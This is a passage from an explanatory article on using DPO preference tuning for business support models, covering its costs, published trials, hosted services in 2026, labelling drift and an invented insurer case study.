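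Because a DPO run costs little more than SFT, a firm can afford a separate one for each segment, often by training a small low-rank adapter on a shared base model. A bad batch of pairs then affects only one segment. T-Tech isolates problems in its SFT models in the same way. If quality drops for one issue, the company returns that issue to human approval and retrains only that issue's models.

Businesses also have to test every version, and hosting a model can cost more than training it. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, each deployed custom model incurs an hourly charge even when nobody uses it, so a business with a separate model for each of ten segments can face ten charges. AWS offers on-demand use for Nova models trained with adapters, which suits segments with little traffic.

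A fixed dataset also lets the firm review the training data before the run. Staff can remove a promise the company can't legally make, or all the labels from one careless reviewer, and train again. Online training generates much of its text during the run, so staff can't review that text beforehand.

T-Tech's review of its own feedback shows why such reading is useful. Over four days, employees rejected 9,370 of the model's suggestions. The team sorted these into seven groups, and annotators read 100 from each. They estimated that 43.2% of the rejections were due to model errors, but that in 37.2% the suggestion was acceptable. Some employees only wanted softer wording or an emoji, and others made an optional check first. Turning all these rejections into preference pairs would have trained the model against many acceptable suggestions.

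Reading the dataset can't reveal what the trained policy will write outside it, so the firm still has to test the responses.

### Trials and a live deployment

*Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots* (Garg, Sharma and Singla, 2024) describes an early customer-care trial of IPO and KTO, two methods related to DPO. The trial started with 880 fictional conversations between customers and agents. GPT-4 listed the rules each agent was following, then wrote a rule-breaking alternative to each compliant message, which gave 8,457 examples. The team trained Mistral 7B Instruct with SFT, then with either IPO or KTO. IPO did better, and the table gives its results. GPT-4 judged the answers. The win rates add up to more than 100%, so they appear to count ties for both sides.

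| Comparison | Followed the rules | Sounded natural | Avoided invented information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One epoch of SFT | 70.4% | 47.7% | 95.8% |
| The same, then IPO | 76.9% | 65.5% | 92.8% |
| Two epochs of SFT | 69.2% | 50.6% | 94.7% |
| One epoch of SFT, then IPO | 74.2% | 64.6% | 91.4% |

The lower half of the table matters most because it compares IPO with SFT run for the same number of epochs, so extra training alone can't explain the gain in naturalness.

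Another experiment used the SFT model's own answers as the rejected responses wherever GPT-4 preferred the original agent's answers. These pairs are close to what a firm gets when staff edit a model's drafts. Rule-following rose from 72.3% to 79.4% and naturalness from 58.1% to 76.4%, but the score for avoiding invented information fell from 98.2% to 93.3%. That score fell in all three comparisons, although Garg and colleagues regard the two kinds of training as roughly equal on it. A business would want to check facts separately from style. GPT-4 wrote much of the training data and also judged the results, and no real customers took part.

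In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used DPO itself to train a specialised agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. They first ran SFT on an 8-billion-parameter model, using 33,000 records of successful searches. The model then made several attempts at each new task, and a stronger language model scored them. The team paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering. DPO raised the model's score on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The largest gain was on GAIA, a test of general assistants, where the score rose from 47.6 to 51.5.

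WebExplorer, a similar agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, scored higher than OffSeeker on three of the six benchmarks and lower on the other three. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard search questions in Chinese, it scored 31.8 to OffSeeker's 26.6. The offline method's clearest advantage was its lower cost. When the OffSeeker team tried GRPO, 50 training steps used about $350 of paid web searches, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. DPO training needed no searches, although collecting the attempts beforehand did. OffSeeker shows that a fixed set of pairs can improve a specialised model, but few business segments have 21,000 pairs or a reliable automatic judge.

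DPO made T-Tech's support model worse at predicting employees' actions. Employees correct the model's suggestions during real support sessions, and the team trained the SFT model on pairs of rejected suggestions and their corrections. Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 70.0% with DPO, and to 68.7% with a related method, anchored preference optimisation.

Using corrections as ordinary SFT examples worked better. When the team added 40,000 of them to 170,000 examples from normal logs, accuracy on difficult cases rose from 14.9% to 25.7%, and accuracy on ordinary cases hardly changed.

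Borovkov and colleagues suggest several causes for DPO's failure. Corrections over-represent difficult cases, many rejections were matters of taste, and some types of correction recurred so often that the model could lower its loss by favouring a common action. They didn't test these explanations separately. Their measure also favours SFT, since it counts how often the model does what an employee did. The result is therefore good evidence against using DPO to choose steps in a procedure, but weaker evidence about tone. Employees accepted most suggested clicks but only 50.8% of suggested messages, so a preference method would have had the most room to improve the wording of messages, but they didn't report DPO's effect on messages alone.

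The system that T-Tech put into service combined SFT with a filter trained on employees' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. The filter, which the team calls a critic, determines whether an action is safe to take without an employee's approval. It runs while the system is in use, whereas PPO's critic is used only in training. In a seven-day test with about 15,500 customers in each group, employees spent an average of 139 seconds per customer with the system and 227 without it, a reduction of 39%. The system completed 45% of sessions on its own, and trained evaluators found no significant change in quality. In a longer test against the company's scripted chatbot, the system reduced employees' time by 16%.

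This is strong evidence for training narrow models on what staff do, but none of the gain came from DPO.

### Hosted services in late 2026

A firm without machine learning engineers can use DPO through a cloud provider, though the choice of providers narrowed in 2026. OpenAI published *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide to choosing between SFT, DPO and reinforcement fine-tuning, in June 2025, but began closing its fine-tuning service less than a year later. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never trained a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and all models tuned from it will shut down on 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's DPO guide.

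Fireworks AI has also stopped accepting new managed DPO jobs, but developers can still run DPO through its lower-level training interface. Both companies closed managed SFT as well, so neither was singling out DPO.

Google calls its service preference tuning, and a Google forum announcement, *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, identifies the method as DPO. The advice on dataset size in the table comes from Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning*. AWS covers its own Nova models and a growing list of open-weight models. It added 12 open-weight models in March, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).

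| Provider | What it offers | Data requirements or advice | Some limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud | DPO for Gemini models | At least 100 to 500 examples advised | Text only |
| AWS | DPO for Nova and open-weight models | At least 1,000 pairs advised for Nova | Nova accepts text and images in DPO, but not video |
| Microsoft | DPO for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, as listed in May | Any fine-tuning job needs 10 examples; hundreds or thousands advised | Files under 512 MB |
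| Together AI | DPO for open-weight models | One chosen and one rejected message per prompt | With long-context adapters, each response gets half the context length |
| Fireworks AI | DPO through its training interface only | The managed service required 3 examples | The managed service accepted only one-turn conversations |
| OpenAI | DPO for active existing customers until 6 January 2027 | One chosen and one rejected message per prompt | Text only, one-turn conversations |

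The minimums are only what the software will accept. Microsoft notes that ten examples are too few to have a noticeable effect. OpenPipe, a smaller provider, asks for at least 500 rows in its *DPO Quick Start*. None of these providers publishes an experiment to support its figure, and the right number depends on how consistent the labels are.

The services also differ in how much they report about a run. Google reports the preference loss on training and validation data. Together AI also reports accuracy, KL divergence and the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so its customers can see whether the chosen responses are becoming less likely. A firm using either service still has to generate responses and compare them.

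The preference pairs are worth more to the firm in the long run than the tuned model, because a hosted model becomes unavailable when the provider retires its base model. It makes sense to store the pairs in a plain format, along with the date, the reviewer and the name of the model that wrote each draft.

### Habits and drift

In a small segment, one experienced employee may supply most of the labels. If she always deletes apologies, the policy learns to stop apologising, whatever the firm's customers would prefer. A colleague can check for this by judging 100 pairs without seeing her labels. In the OpenAI summarisation project, labellers and researchers agreed about three-quarters of the time. If the colleague and the employee agreed only about 50% of the time, her labels would mostly reflect personal taste, and collecting more from her wouldn't help.

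Consistent edits can also push the policy too far. Most editors shorten drafts, so most of the pairs may favour the shorter reply. As in the experiment with section headings, such pairs favour one direction without setting a limit, so the trained model may become curt. Including some pairs in which the shorter reply lost because it left something out helps set that limit.

Old preference pairs can also teach the model outdated facts. Suppose an employee corrected a draft that gave the excess on a policy, the part of a claim the customer pays, as £200 when it was £250. If the excess later rises to £300, further training on that pair still makes £250 more likely. It is safer to put current facts in the prompt and correct any factual errors in both responses, so that the two differ only in style. The pair then remains useful when the facts change, and an employee can update the prompt without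 retraining the model.

Customers change too. A storm brings in anxious first-time claimants, who may find a reply that suited the usual customers brusque. T-Tech watches for such changes by tracking customer satisfaction and employees' corrections for each issue. It also checks daily for screen elements its models haven't seen, and trains on recent data instead of keeping one dataset for years.

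### Choosing between methods

Prompting is the best choice when someone can write the rule down. An instruction such as "Keep replies under 120 words and give the claim number first" needs no training, and the firm can change it in a minute. Even when the standard is harder to express, a tuned model has to beat the baseline of a strong model with clear instructions and a few good examples.

SFT is better when the firm has good responses but nothing to compare them with, or when the model doesn't yet know the task. Microsoft advises customers to start with SFT for most projects and lists style and tone among its uses. Other vendors list the same uses for DPO. A firm with preference pairs can find out which method works better for its own segment by running SFT on the chosen responses alone and comparing the result with DPO. If DPO does no better, the rejected responses have added nothing useful.

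DPO is a good option when the SFT model is already competent and reviewers can still reliably tell its better responses from its worse ones. Google, OpenAI and Together AI describe running SFT before DPO, and *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026), a study of online review management, also runs SFT before its own preference method.

Reinforcement learning is usually a better choice than DPO when a program can check the answer. Software can test whether a model extracted the right total from an invoice or whether a database query returned the right rows, and the model can then learn from its own attempts. Cloud providers now sell reinforcement fine-tuning, and all three items in the April fine-tuning update from Microsoft (2026) concerned it, including new models for grading responses. However, a model that grades tone is an imperfect reward, so using one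 brings back the risk of over-optimisation.

Many business replies combine both kinds of requirement. An insurer can use a program to block any reply with the wrong claim number and use DPO only for the wording. The insurer then doesn't need preference pairs to teach the model arithmetic or record-keeping.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an insurer called Larch Home uses a model to draft replies to emails about water damage. Between January and October, its staff produced 2,000 preference pairs by editing the drafts.

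A random split would put emails about the same claim in both the training and test sets, and the results would look better than they should. Larch Home therefore splits the pairs by date and by customer.

| Use | Pairs | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 1,440 | January to August |
| Choosing a checkpoint | 160 | January to August, from different customers |
| Final test | 340 | September and October, from new customers only |
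| Left out | 60 | September and October, from customers already in the earlier data |

Larch Home runs SFT on the 1,440 chosen replies, then DPO on the pairs. With a batch size of 64, one epoch of DPO is only 23 updates, so settings from research runs with tens of thousands of pairs may hardly change the model. The firm uses batches of 16, which gives 90 updates, and tries two learning rates. Reviewers pick the best checkpoint using replies to the 160 validation prompts.

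For the final test, the DPO and SFT models each answer the 340 held-out emails. Two employees who made none of the original edits compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them. They prefer the DPO model's reply 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about five points, so training on the pairs improved the replies beyond what SFT achieved. The DPO model wins 52% of comparisons with a larger general model given a page of written instructions. That difference is too small to show which is better, and the firm keeps its own model because it is cheaper to run.

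The reviewers also check the replies for factual errors. On the water-damage emails, the SFT model makes nine and the DPO model makes 11, which is no clear difference. The firm then tests both models on 200 emails about car insurance, which is outside the segment. The DPO model gives the wrong excess in 15 replies and the SFT model in six. Larch Home therefore sends only water-damage emails to the DPO model.

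In the first month of use, staff send 280 of a random sample of 400 drafts (70%) without any real change. The firm repeats this check every month. If the share falls below 65%, a reviewer reads the edits, and if the problem is style, the team collects 300 new pairs. If the true rate were still 70%, chance alone would trigger this review in less than 2% of months. The new pairs have to come from the current model's drafts and include some comparisons on routine emails, so that the dataset doesn't consist entirely of failures. The team then trains again from the SFT model on the old and new pairs together, and sets aside the most recent customers for a new test.

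In March, Larch Home stops covering damage from garden pipes, and the share of unedited drafts drops to 61%. The reviewer finds that most of the edits correct statements about pipes. The firm adds the new exclusion to the prompt, removes 45 old pairs containing promises of that cover, and waits for April's figure before collecting more pairs.
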